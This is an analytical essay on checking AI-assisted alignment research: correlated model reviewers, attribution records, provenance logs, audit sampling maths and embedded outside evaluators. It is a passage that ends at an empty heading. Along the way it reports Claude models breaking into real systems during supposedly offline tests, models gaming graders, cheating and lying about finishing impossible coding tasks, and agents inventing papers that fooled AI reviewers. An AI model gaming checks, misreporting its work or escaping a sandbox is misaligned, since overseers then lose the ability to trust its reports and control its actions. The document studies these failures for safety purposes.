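Anthropic has disclosed several cases in which Claude helped with safety evaluations. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, staff used the model "extensively" to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could have used this work to influence how its abilities were measured. The company didn't consider the risk significant, because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous hidden goals and had found no evidence of any.

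The second reason would be partly circular if Opus 4.6 had also worked on the tests that looked for such goals. In its paragraph on the subject, Anthropic doesn't list the model's fixes or name anyone who checked them, but it warns that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. In Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the card, *Claude Opus 4.6*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford objects that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models did so much of the evaluation.

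Anthropic regularly uses models in its behavioural audits. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.8, two Claude models each worked through about 1,300 scenarios, most of them written by people, and tried to draw out surprising or harmful behaviour. Another model then scored the transcripts on several dozen measures. Claude Opus 4.7 also helped summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts, and researchers read summaries and some of the transcripts behind them. They found that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to please a grader instead of doing the task as intended.

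The two investigators generally agreed, and using only one of them would not have reversed any significant difference between models. But *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum review, argues that evaluators from the same family may agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic has tested whether Claude gives higher marks to transcripts labelled as Claude's. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, this bias was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for some other Claude models. This is reassuring about favouritism but doesn't rule out shared blind spots.

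Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview check a near-final draft of the Opus 4.8 alignment assessment for misrepresentations and important omissions, with access to many of the company's internal discussions. The model found no false statements, but it pointed out that no evaluation had specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would have been desirable and published the assessment without them.

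The system card includes both the main prompt and the resulting review, which is close to what ICLR will ask of its 2027 reviewers. It also discloses that Claude had reviewed the previous model's assessment and that, unless staff told it to avoid that earlier review, it found the text and produced something very similar. Even with that precaution, the review could show only that the draft matched what Anthropic's staff believed. If the staff had misunderstood an experiment, a faithful summary would repeat the mistake. Similar reviews appear in another Anthropic system card and in the company's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger from its models more broadly.

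Anthropic reported that a search by AI agents had missed an incident involving its own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. The agents searched about 141,000 transcripts and had identified three such incidents by July. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

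Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Claude read only the flagged transcripts, so the search could have missed an incident that left none of those signs.

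## Whether the evidence from peer review carries over to automated alignment research

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if the agents that helped produce it never tried to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues worry about research that looks convincing, passes careful human checks and still contains serious errors. They set sabotage aside. They also set aside the case in which nobody finds a way to align the next system, because the developers would then know they had failed.

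Such errors can arise because nobody can directly measure what is being assessed. A developer can't safely put a powerful system where it could do great harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead test substitutes, such as how honestly a model answers questions or how well a technique works on a weaker model, and judge what the results imply about the real system. Scientists have often made such judgments badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

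Physicists recover from such mistakes because they keep building on an idea until it fails. Bowkis and colleagues don't think alignment researchers can rely on this. If an assessment is too optimistic, people may discover the error only by releasing a misaligned system.

They expect this problem to be worse when agents do alignment research than when people do it, partly because of how developers train agents. Suppose an agent makes ten calculation errors and ten interpretation errors in every hundred papers, and reviewers catch nine of the calculation errors but only one of the interpretation errors. Training the agent to win reviewers' approval will remove most of the calculation errors. The papers will be better, but reviewers will catch only about a tenth of the remaining errors instead of half, so their review will add very little.

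Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can produce more research than people have time to read closely, and they may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow. Agents' errors are also more likely to coincide than people's, because agents share weights, training data and training methods.

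Some of this is a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, but they accept that many errors by current models are fairly easy to catch.

### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can be far too confident even if every paper behind it is sound within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers written by agents, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten happen to assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do, so a reader who treats the papers as independent will be too confident that scheming is unlikely.

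They give no numbers, but a calculation shows how large the mistake could be. Suppose the reader starts at even odds that the new agent is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. Ten independent papers then bring the odds against scheming to 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case a scheming agent would produce the same ten results as easily as any other agent. The odds against scheming become

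1 / (0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 9.9 to 1,

which is a probability of about 9%. Another ninety papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

Papers can also depend on each other because the same agents wrote them or because their reviewers share a bias. Some of these links are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique, but others appear suddenly. For instance, if a new agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once. Basing an assessment on a few key papers would make the links easier to trace, but if an agent picks the papers, readers have to trust its choice.

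### From conference reviews to safety assessments

Undisclosed language model use in peer review is a real case of people relying on checks whose origin they don't know. The argument that it tells us something about safety assessments has five premises, the last of which follows from the others:

1. Overloaded checkers hand part of the checking to language models, whatever the rules say.
2. The finished text doesn't reliably show that they did.
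3. Checks by similar models tend to share blind spots.
4. Safety assessments depend on many such checks.
5. A check of unknown origin should therefore count for less than one that a competent person made independently.

Nobody seems to have published this whole argument, which joins the literature on peer review with the literature on automated alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues don't discuss conference reviewing. The closest link between the two is *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, in which Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) worry that staff at AI companies no longer understand the work they approve. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a similar problem in science generally, where an automated reviewer can reward a paper without detecting that its findings are unreliable.

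### Paid staff and unpaid reviewers

A laboratory pays its researchers, chooses them for their expertise and can hold them responsible for what they approve, whereas ICML's reviewers were unpaid and many of them had to serve. This probably makes some difference to how far the evidence carries over. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automated advice.

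But paid staff can be overloaded too. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. As of August 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that the model completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises and approves the output. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, says that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another's output. These are only two people's remarks, but they describe staff handing over the checking.

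Bodkin and colleagues also measured how closely people review code in about 2,100 open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, a typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. If reviewers had written as many comments as before on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. So reviewers may be working as hard as before but giving each line much less attention. The numbers don't show whether models took over the rest of the checking.

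The handover to AI is easier to see in research papers. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the builders of a system called ScientistTwo used it to generate 86 papers and assessed them mainly with AI reviewers. People read only 33 of the papers.

Safety assessments have deadlines too. Anthropic staff put together the draft alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 under time pressure, according to a review Anthropic had a model write. The technology site allthings.how reports that Anthropic broadly agreed.

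Overload and delegation carry over to AI laboratories, but disobedience mostly doesn't. The 22.5% of surveyed ICML reviewers who admitted using a model under the ban were breaking a rule, whereas AI companies want their staff to use models. If a laboratory required a person to make certain checks unaided, some staff might ignore the requirement, as those reviewers did.

### What a laboratory can know about its own checks

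ICML couldn't see its reviewers' chats, so it had to look for traces of language model use in their reviews. The most important difference in automated alignment research is that a laboratory runs its own models and can keep a record of every prompt and reply. It therefore doesn't need a text classifier to find out whether a model drafted an analysis.

Logs are less useful for finding out what a person did. A log may show that a researcher opened a result and approved it four minutes later, but not whether they understood it. Anthropic and OpenAI both report how often staff intervene in their agents' work. This frequency doesn't measure understanding because, as Bodkin and colleagues argue, people may intervene either because they understood the code and found a mistake or because the output looked wrong.

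Staff may also use tools that the laboratory doesn't log. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which workers preferred a commercial AI tool to the internal ones their employer had approved, and disagreed about what the employer's policy required. This is probably less of a problem at a company whose own models are among the best available, though someone could still run a model on their own computer.

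People outside the laboratory don't have the logs, so a finished assessment can hide the origin of its checks from them even if the laboratory could trace it. Readers of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, for instance, can't tell which results depended on the model's debugging of its own evaluations, though Anthropic might be able to find out from its records.

### Shared blind spots, and errors that models catch

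Evidence that models share errors comes mostly from tests of the models themselves, so it doesn't depend on how similar alignment research is to peer review. Kim, Garg and colleagues had models judge other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. As a result, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

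This matters for automated research because the model reviewing a piece of work usually comes from the same family as the model that produced it, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

Using a different kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised "decision models" as graders. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the correct labels, and language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. A second company's decision model showed a similar pattern. Some of these shared errors may instead reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the labels, so the models' true errors could overlap less than it appears.

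Supporters of automated checking can reply that people miss a great deal too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues that human reviewers overlook most planted errors, agree only weakly with each other and improve little with training. It concludes that nothing a reviewer contributes comes from being human. According to the planned Alignment journal, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found problems in the design and statistics of clinical trials that some human reviewers at *NEJM AI*, a medical journal, had overlooked. The editors had tried the models only on manuscripts they already expected to accept, so these were flaws in fairly good papers.

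Models can also judge AI research much as experts do. In two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI reviewers and human experts assessed papers written by agents and broadly agreed on many of the papers' limitations. The AI reviewers also reliably rejected the drafts. This is encouraging, but the papers were so weak that a reviewer that rejected everything would have made the same decisions. The agents also didn't reconsider their data or methods when the reviews gave them reason to.

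AI reviewers do much worse when someone sets out to fool them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a test in which agents invented papers without running real experiments, and AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. That is the highest rate from a deliberate attack, and honest agents wouldn't fool reviewers that often by accident. However, agents trained to win a reviewer's approval could learn some of the same tricks without anyone intending it.

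Even a model that checks work better than most people can therefore add little if a similar model has already checked the same work.

### Results that need no reviewer

In the strongest cases, readers don't have to trust a reviewer. If a computer can verify a proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it. Chen and colleagues likewise had a program score their agents' attempts to reduce deception and other bad behaviour.

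Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), says we can judge a piece of work by examining the work itself or by considering the process that produced it. A reader of a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics or rely on the authors' reputation and peer review. People usually do some of both. A manager may be able to find honest mistakes in an employee's code but not deliberately hidden ones, and so has to consider whether the employee would hide any. Undisclosed model use damages the evidence about process, and that evidence matters most when readers can't judge the work directly.

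Carlsmith then divides research by how people can evaluate it. Sometimes they only need to see whether a number improved. In what he calls normal science, they also have to interpret experiments, but new data can prove them wrong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

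He considers much of alignment research normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it. People have made steady progress in biology and physics, and alignment researchers can run experiments at the speed of a computer, with access to everything inside the model. Companies will also want to solve the problem of evaluating AI research for commercial reasons.

Carlsmith proposes using this automated empirical research to improve checks on conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets people find mistakes they had missed. A laboratory could use such tests to learn how reliable its checks are before depending on them.

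This is a good answer to the claim that automated alignment research can't be trustworthy, but it doesn't remove the need for judgement. Carlsmith himself thinks a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. A wrong assumption shared by ten papers would distort that estimate. Bowkis and colleagues say that current methods for using AI to help people judge difficult work, such as having two models debate a question, don't deal well with evidence whose uncertainties are linked. They want experiments much like Carlsmith's, so they disagree with him mainly about how much existing methods can achieve.

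A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's essay raises a further difficulty. Developers can judge research on AI capabilities by its eventual results, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, but for alignment they may have only fallible human judgement and no second chance.

Measurable results can also stop being informative when they matter most. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out that a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached them, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and an internal survey. None of the 16 participants thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, although some thought it might with sufficiently powerful ones. This was a judgement about ability, but assessing alignment is likely to need at least as much judgement.

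Even when a score is clear, a reviewer may need to confirm that it was obtained honestly. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a program measured the improvement, but copies of the same model that powered the agents helped to look for cheating. An error shared by those copies could have let an invalid result through, even if its score was accurate.

### How much less a check should count

In ICML's randomised trial, its policies on model use had almost no effect on scores or decisions. The most direct objection from peer review is that if model use made so little difference there, perhaps readers shouldn't discount a check because a model may have made it.

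The trial counts against the idea that allowing some model help makes reviewers much harsher or more lenient. But Kim and colleagues compared averages, which can stay the same even when reviewers' mistakes become more correlated. The danger that worries Bowkis and colleagues would therefore have been hard to detect in the trial even if it was there.

Another objection is that undisclosed use misleads nobody if everyone assumes that models were used. Alignment researchers already use them heavily. The planned Alignment journal considers it infeasible to stop reviewers from using models, and intends to allow any AI tool while holding reviewers responsible for what they write. Readers of such reviews wouldn't mistake them for unaided work.

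They would still have to decide how much each review adds. If they assume the same thing about every review, they cannot tell an expert's independent reading from a pasted-in answer, so they must discount both equally. The journal tentatively plans to have reviewers tick a box to disclose their AI use, which everyone in the review discussion would see. A tick is a rough guide, since the AI may have done anything from correcting grammar to writing the whole argument, but it is more useful than making the same assumption about everyone.

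The right discount depends on what the earlier checks could have missed. Suppose that a model has already checked a result. An independent expert would catch 60% of the flaws that got past it, while another copy of the same model would catch only 10%. If a reader knows that someone made a second check but thinks it equally likely that it came from the expert or the copy, they should expect it to catch

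0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

of those flaws. The check is worth something, but much less than the expert's.

A check of unknown origin can also deserve more weight than one by the expert. If the second model were quite different from the first and caught 80% of the remaining flaws, the same reader should expect such a check to catch 70%, more than the expert would. Checks of unknown origin therefore don't always deserve less weight, but they do when the unknown checker is likely to miss what earlier checkers missed, as it often will where one company's models do most of the work.

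### What carries over

The evidence of shared errors carries over most strongly, because researchers have observed such errors directly in the kind of models that laboratories use. The effect of overload also carries over well. Staff at AI companies describe the same pressure as conference reviewers do, and agents can add work to check much faster than authors can.

The evidence about concealment carries over only weakly, because laboratories mostly permit the use of models and can record it, so they have less reason than a conference to guess whether a model was used. The problem remains for outside readers and for laboratories that don't record which results a person actually examined. The evidence about the quality of reviews is also a weak guide, since judging a finished conference paper is different from deciding whether a body of experiments shows that a system is safe.

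The specific numbers don't carry over. ICML's 22.5% doesn't measure how many safety checks a model made, and the overlap Gusev measured between ICLR reviews is not an estimate of how closely the errors of two research agents coincide. The trial's near-zero effect on acceptance doesn't show that delegating safety checks is harmless. Researchers would have to study the laboratories' own checks to learn any of this.

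## What records and audits AI-assisted research would need

Suppose a laboratory's safety assessment relies on a finding, produced mostly by AI agents, that a new training method makes a model a third less likely to flatter its users. Whoever decides whether to release the model will want to know how far to trust the finding, and a note that "AI tools assisted this research" won't help much.

Disclosing that AI agents did some of the research corrects the impression that people did all of it, but readers still can't tell which parts the agents did or whether anyone checked them. An attribution record lists who or what did each step and who or what checked it. It might show, for example, that the same model wrote and reviewed the code. The record could still be wrong, because people forget what they delegated and may exaggerate how carefully they checked the work.

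Provenance logs hold the evidence behind the record: prompts, replies, code versions and the results of every run. They make a false record harder to sustain and preserve runs left out of the paper. But an experiment can have perfect logs and still be badly designed. Finding such flaws requires an audit, in which someone else tests the work itself. An audit can uncover a mistake that everyone involved missed, although the auditor may miss it too.

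The cost rises from disclosure to audit, which is probably why most journals and conferences stop at disclosure.

### What authors' statements contain

BMJ Group, which publishes medical journals, has required authors since April 2024 to disclose and describe any use of AI. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues examined 25,114 papers submitted to 49 of its journals over the following months. Only 1,431 submissions (5.7%) disclosed any use. Low rates like this are common when authors or reviewers have to report their own use.

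Of those who disclosed AI use, 87% said they had used it to improve their writing. Another 107 reported using it for translation, 87 for generating data or other output, 44 for collecting or analysing data, and only 15 for writing code. If these disclosures were complete, AI would have written code for about one submission in 1,700, which is hard to believe even for medical research in 2024. AlFayyad and colleagues also suspect underreporting. They cite surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their work, although those researchers may not have used it for every paper.

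Authors may omit a model's role without meaning to deceive. Kim and colleagues cite research on an "AI ghostwriter" effect, in which people don't consider themselves authors of text a model wrote for them, but don't credit the model either. A form that asks who did each step avoids the awkward question of authorship.

The Agents4Science 2025 conference, which invited papers with AI systems as lead authors, had a form on which authors graded four parts of the work (developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing) on a scale from almost entirely human to almost entirely AI. A reader could learn from the grades, for example, that a person had the idea and a model did most of the analysis, but not which model it was or whether anyone checked its work.

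Gusev, who measured how often reviewers of the same paper raise the same problems, disclosed AI use in a short statement instead. According to the statement, people came up with the idea, outlined the experiments and acted as "supervisors and editors", while Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra wrote all the code and text. Gusev names the coding tool each model ran in and accepts full responsibility for the content.

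This statement is unusually frank, but a reader can't tell from it which of the two models wrote the code that calculates the overlap, or whether the other model or a person read that code. Gusev used other models to check the extraction and matching of criticisms, but a mistake in the final calculation would probably have affected every model's results alike. Nothing suggests that there is such a mistake.

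### A record for one finding

An attribution record for the finding about flattery could cover questions like these in half a page. The example below is invented, including the names.

| Step | Who did it | Who checked it, and how | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Claude Opus 4.8 proposed twelve methods and Dana Osei chose one | Nobody | Log of the proposals |
| Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra read all of it, Osei read the scoring script | Saved code, logs of both models |
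| Metric | Osei chose two benchmarks before training began | Per Lindqvist read 50 of the 400 questions | Dated plan |
| Analysis | Claude Opus 4.8 | Osei recalculated the main result from the raw scores | Scores from all 14 runs |
| Writing | Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a draft and Osei rewrote the conclusions | Lindqvist compared each claim with the results | Saved drafts |
| Independent test | Lindqvist ran the method on a benchmark the agents had never seen | Nobody | Scores and settings |
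| Responsible person | Osei for the finding, Lindqvist for the independent test | | |

The most useful entries may be the ones that read "Nobody", because writing them down lets a laboratory decide whether the gap matters. In this case, it may not matter much that nobody questioned the choice of idea. The record also needs to specify what the reviewer did, since "a human reviewed the analysis" could mean reading the code, running it or recalculating a result by another route, which are very different checks.

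It is important to record exact model versions because people discover a model's weaknesses after they have used it. If it turned out next year that Claude Opus 4.8 mishandled a certain kind of missing data, the laboratory could look up every finding whose analysis depended on that model. Without the versions, it would have to recheck everything or accept that some findings might be wrong.

A good record would also list the main assumptions behind the finding. Someone assembling a safety assessment could then spot papers that share an assumption, like the ten that Bowkis and colleagues imagine, and avoid counting them as independent evidence. The list would only help with assumptions the authors know they are making.

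Software could fill in most of the models' entries. People would have to enter their own checks, which takes time, so full records make sense only for findings that could change a decision. For a minor result in an appendix, a sentence like Gusev's would be enough.

### Whether honesty costs authors anything

Authors may fear that an honest record of their AI use will count against them, and there is evidence that they are right. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people placed less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who didn't, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. Authors therefore have an incentive to disclose if they expect to be found out, and to keep quiet otherwise.

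Those experiments studied people such as professors, managers and analysts, not authors submitting papers. There is less evidence from journals. The AACR's higher rejection rate was for manuscripts in which a classifier detected AI-generated text, not for those whose authors disclosed it. At the BMJ journals, AlFayyad and colleagues found no link between a journal's acceptance rate and how often its authors disclosed AI use, so authors don't seem to have been more secretive at more selective journals. The study didn't report whether editors rejected manuscripts more often when authors disclosed AI use.

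A venue can reduce the penalty for disclosing model use by asking everyone for the same record, including people who used no model, so that submitting one doesn't imply that someone used a model. It can also punish false entries but not truthful ones. Kim and colleagues cite the argument that bans mainly give people a reason to conceal what they do, and a record that could get an author's paper rejected would have the same effect.

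Another option is to hide the record from reviewers until they have submitted their scores. This protects the author from stigma, but it means reviewers can't use the record to decide what most needs checking. The trade may be worth it for a conference paper but probably isn't for a safety assessment, where readers need that guidance more and authors face less stigma because people at AI companies already assume that agents did much of the work.

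### Keeping the logs

An attribution record is only as reliable as whoever fills it in, so a laboratory shouldn't leave that entirely to its agents. According to OpenAI figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, GPT-5.5 lied about completing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. The rate should be lower on ordinary research tasks, which are rarely impossible, but an agent under pressure to produce a result may be in a similar position.

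Logs are especially good at exposing selective reporting. Suppose an agent trains a worthless method twenty times from different random starting points, and each run has a 5% chance of looking like a real improvement. The chance that at least one run will look like one is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If a paper reports only one of twenty runs, its code and numbers will still be genuine, and only the logs will show the other nineteen. Some agents in the experiment by Wen and colleagues did much the same thing. Storing logs outside the agents' workspaces, as the researchers did, prevents accidental deletion. To guard against an agent that deliberately hides what it did, a laboratory would need storage that agents can add to but can't edit.

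In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems that carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper. They looked for four faults: picking unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and choosing which results to report after seeing them. Checks that included the code and logs detected these faults far better than checks of the paper alone. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the code and logs from anyone who submits AI-generated research.

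The comparison favoured logs because all four faults happen during the work and leave traces in them. Logs would help less with a mistaken interpretation, which is often visible in the paper itself.

An auditor can use the logs without reading all of them, which nobody could do. Nine agents working for 800 hours produce more text than their supervisors could read in months, and Anthropic had to search some 481 million transcripts when it looked for break-ins by its own models. An auditor who doubts a particular number can look up how the agent got it, and one with no particular suspicion can read a random sample. A laboratory can also have a model search everything, as Anthropic did, but the search will miss whatever that model tends to overlook.

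What people do is harder to log. A venue that supplies the model, as NeurIPS has begun to do, gets a record of every question a reviewer asks it, but not of how carefully the reviewer read the paper. In the invented record above, the saved files could show that Osei recalculated the main result, though they couldn't show that Lindqvist paid attention while reading the 50 questions.

### Testing the work

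The most direct audit is to test the result on data the agents never used, as Wen and colleagues did with two of their agents' methods. Each training run in their study took less than two hours, so at about $22 an hour for an agent and its computing, ten more runs would have cost at most about $440. Repeating the test on a production-scale model costs far more.

The test data usually take the most work. Someone has to find or label examples that the agents haven't seen and that aren't in their training data, then keep them secret. The laboratory can also use them only a few times, because every score it sends back helps the agents pick methods that happen to suit that test.

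A laboratory can test its reviewers by inserting known mistakes into some papers or code and counting how many they catch. In the conference experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, one of 79 human reviews caught the planted flaw (1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches up to about 7%). Another flaw might have been much easier to spot, so this isn't a general measure of human reviewers, but it is a reason to test them before relying on them.

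A laboratory needs to plant many errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If the reviewer catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. If each check takes two hours, 100 checks take 200 hours of an expert's time. Someone also has to invent the errors and make sure that none of them ends up in a published result.

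The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. People tend to plant mistakes that people would make, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make some that a person wouldn't think of. Reviewers may therefore catch fewer of the agents' real errors than their test scores suggest. Collecting mistakes that agents have made and planting them in other work would help a little.

Having a model from another family review the work is the cheapest of these practices. The AI reviews at AAAI's 2026 conference cost less than a dollar a paper. A second model adds less the more it misses the same errors as the first, and researchers can measure this overlap by planting errors. Suppose two models each review the same 100 planted errors, and the first misses 40 while the second misses 30. If their misses were unrelated, the second model would catch 70% of the errors the first had missed, leaving 12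 that escaped both. If 25 escape both, the second model has caught only 15 of the first model's 40 misses. A laboratory that looked only at each model's own score would overestimate how many errors the two catch together.

### How many results to check again

An auditor can also choose results at random and do them again from the raw data. Let p be the share of results that contain a fault, and s the chance that a re-check spots a fault that is there. A single random re-check finds a fault with probability ps, so the chance that n of them all find nothing is (1 − ps)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, that has to equal 5%, which gives

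n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps).

The table shows the number of re-checks for various values, rounded up.

| Share of results with a fault (p) | Every fault spotted (s = 1) | Half spotted (s = 0.5) | One in ten spotted (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

In the August 2026 experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, monitors identified cheating in 2.4% of the agents' methods. At that rate, an auditor would need 124 perfect re-checks to be 95% sure of finding at least one case, or 249 if the re-checks catch only half the cases. Either number is feasible, but if only 1% of results had faults and the re-checks caught half of them, the auditor would need 598 for the same confidence. At two hours each, that is about 1,200 hours, or thirty working weeks for one person. Agents could do it for roughly $26,000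 at $22 an hour, more than the April experiment cost to run.

Improving the checks often takes less work than doing more of them. If 1% of results are faulty, a reviewer who catches only one fault in 79 would need almost 24,000 re-checks to have the same 95% chance of finding at least one. Auditors should therefore start by planting errors to measure s, because guessing it too high can make the sample far too small.

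If the checkers all share a kind of error and can't detect it at all, s in the formula is zero, and no number of re-checks is enough. A copy of the model that did the research may be unable to detect exactly the errors that matter.

An audit designed to find at least one fault can still miss many. Suppose an auditor re-checks 299 randomly chosen results with a method that catches every fault, and finds none. The auditor can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 1%, but out of 10,000 results, nearly a hundred could still be faulty. In a safety assessment, one of these might reverse the conclusion. A sensible laboratory would check every result that the conclusion depends on and sample the rest at random.

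### Outside evaluators

Laboratories can do all of this themselves, but they have a stake in the results. Outsiders have traditionally tested a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because testing at that stage could not have caught incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The causes of that attack arose much earlier in development. A similar argument supports giving a paper's auditor the logs.

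Anthropic and OpenAI have both now let evaluators inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions. The first team is six people from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to redact predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

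This is formally an improvement on the earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's account of misalignment for METR under those terms, which allowed Anthropic to block the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the risk report, so there was less to redact.

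METR's next work, from November, shows the value and limits of closer access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had studied a private version of the report and much other unpublished data, without which an outsider would have found it much harder to question the company's judgement.

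Readers can't easily check METR's judgement in turn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

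OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire will study what goes on inside models during training.

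Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the pilot's terms. For six weeks from early December, the nonprofit's staff can examine some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, along with many transcripts and the unedited reasoning of a handful of models. At least one of those models is for internal use only, and Transluce can't publish any results about it. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for redactions of anything that isn't public. Transluce says its staff do not have employee-like access. It takes no payment, and it may tell readers which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

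Conversations with staff are a particular difficulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's evaluators must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

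Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Von Arx's point is strong, because an evaluator that sees only what it knows to ask for will mostly find problems it already suspected.

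### Confidentiality and independence

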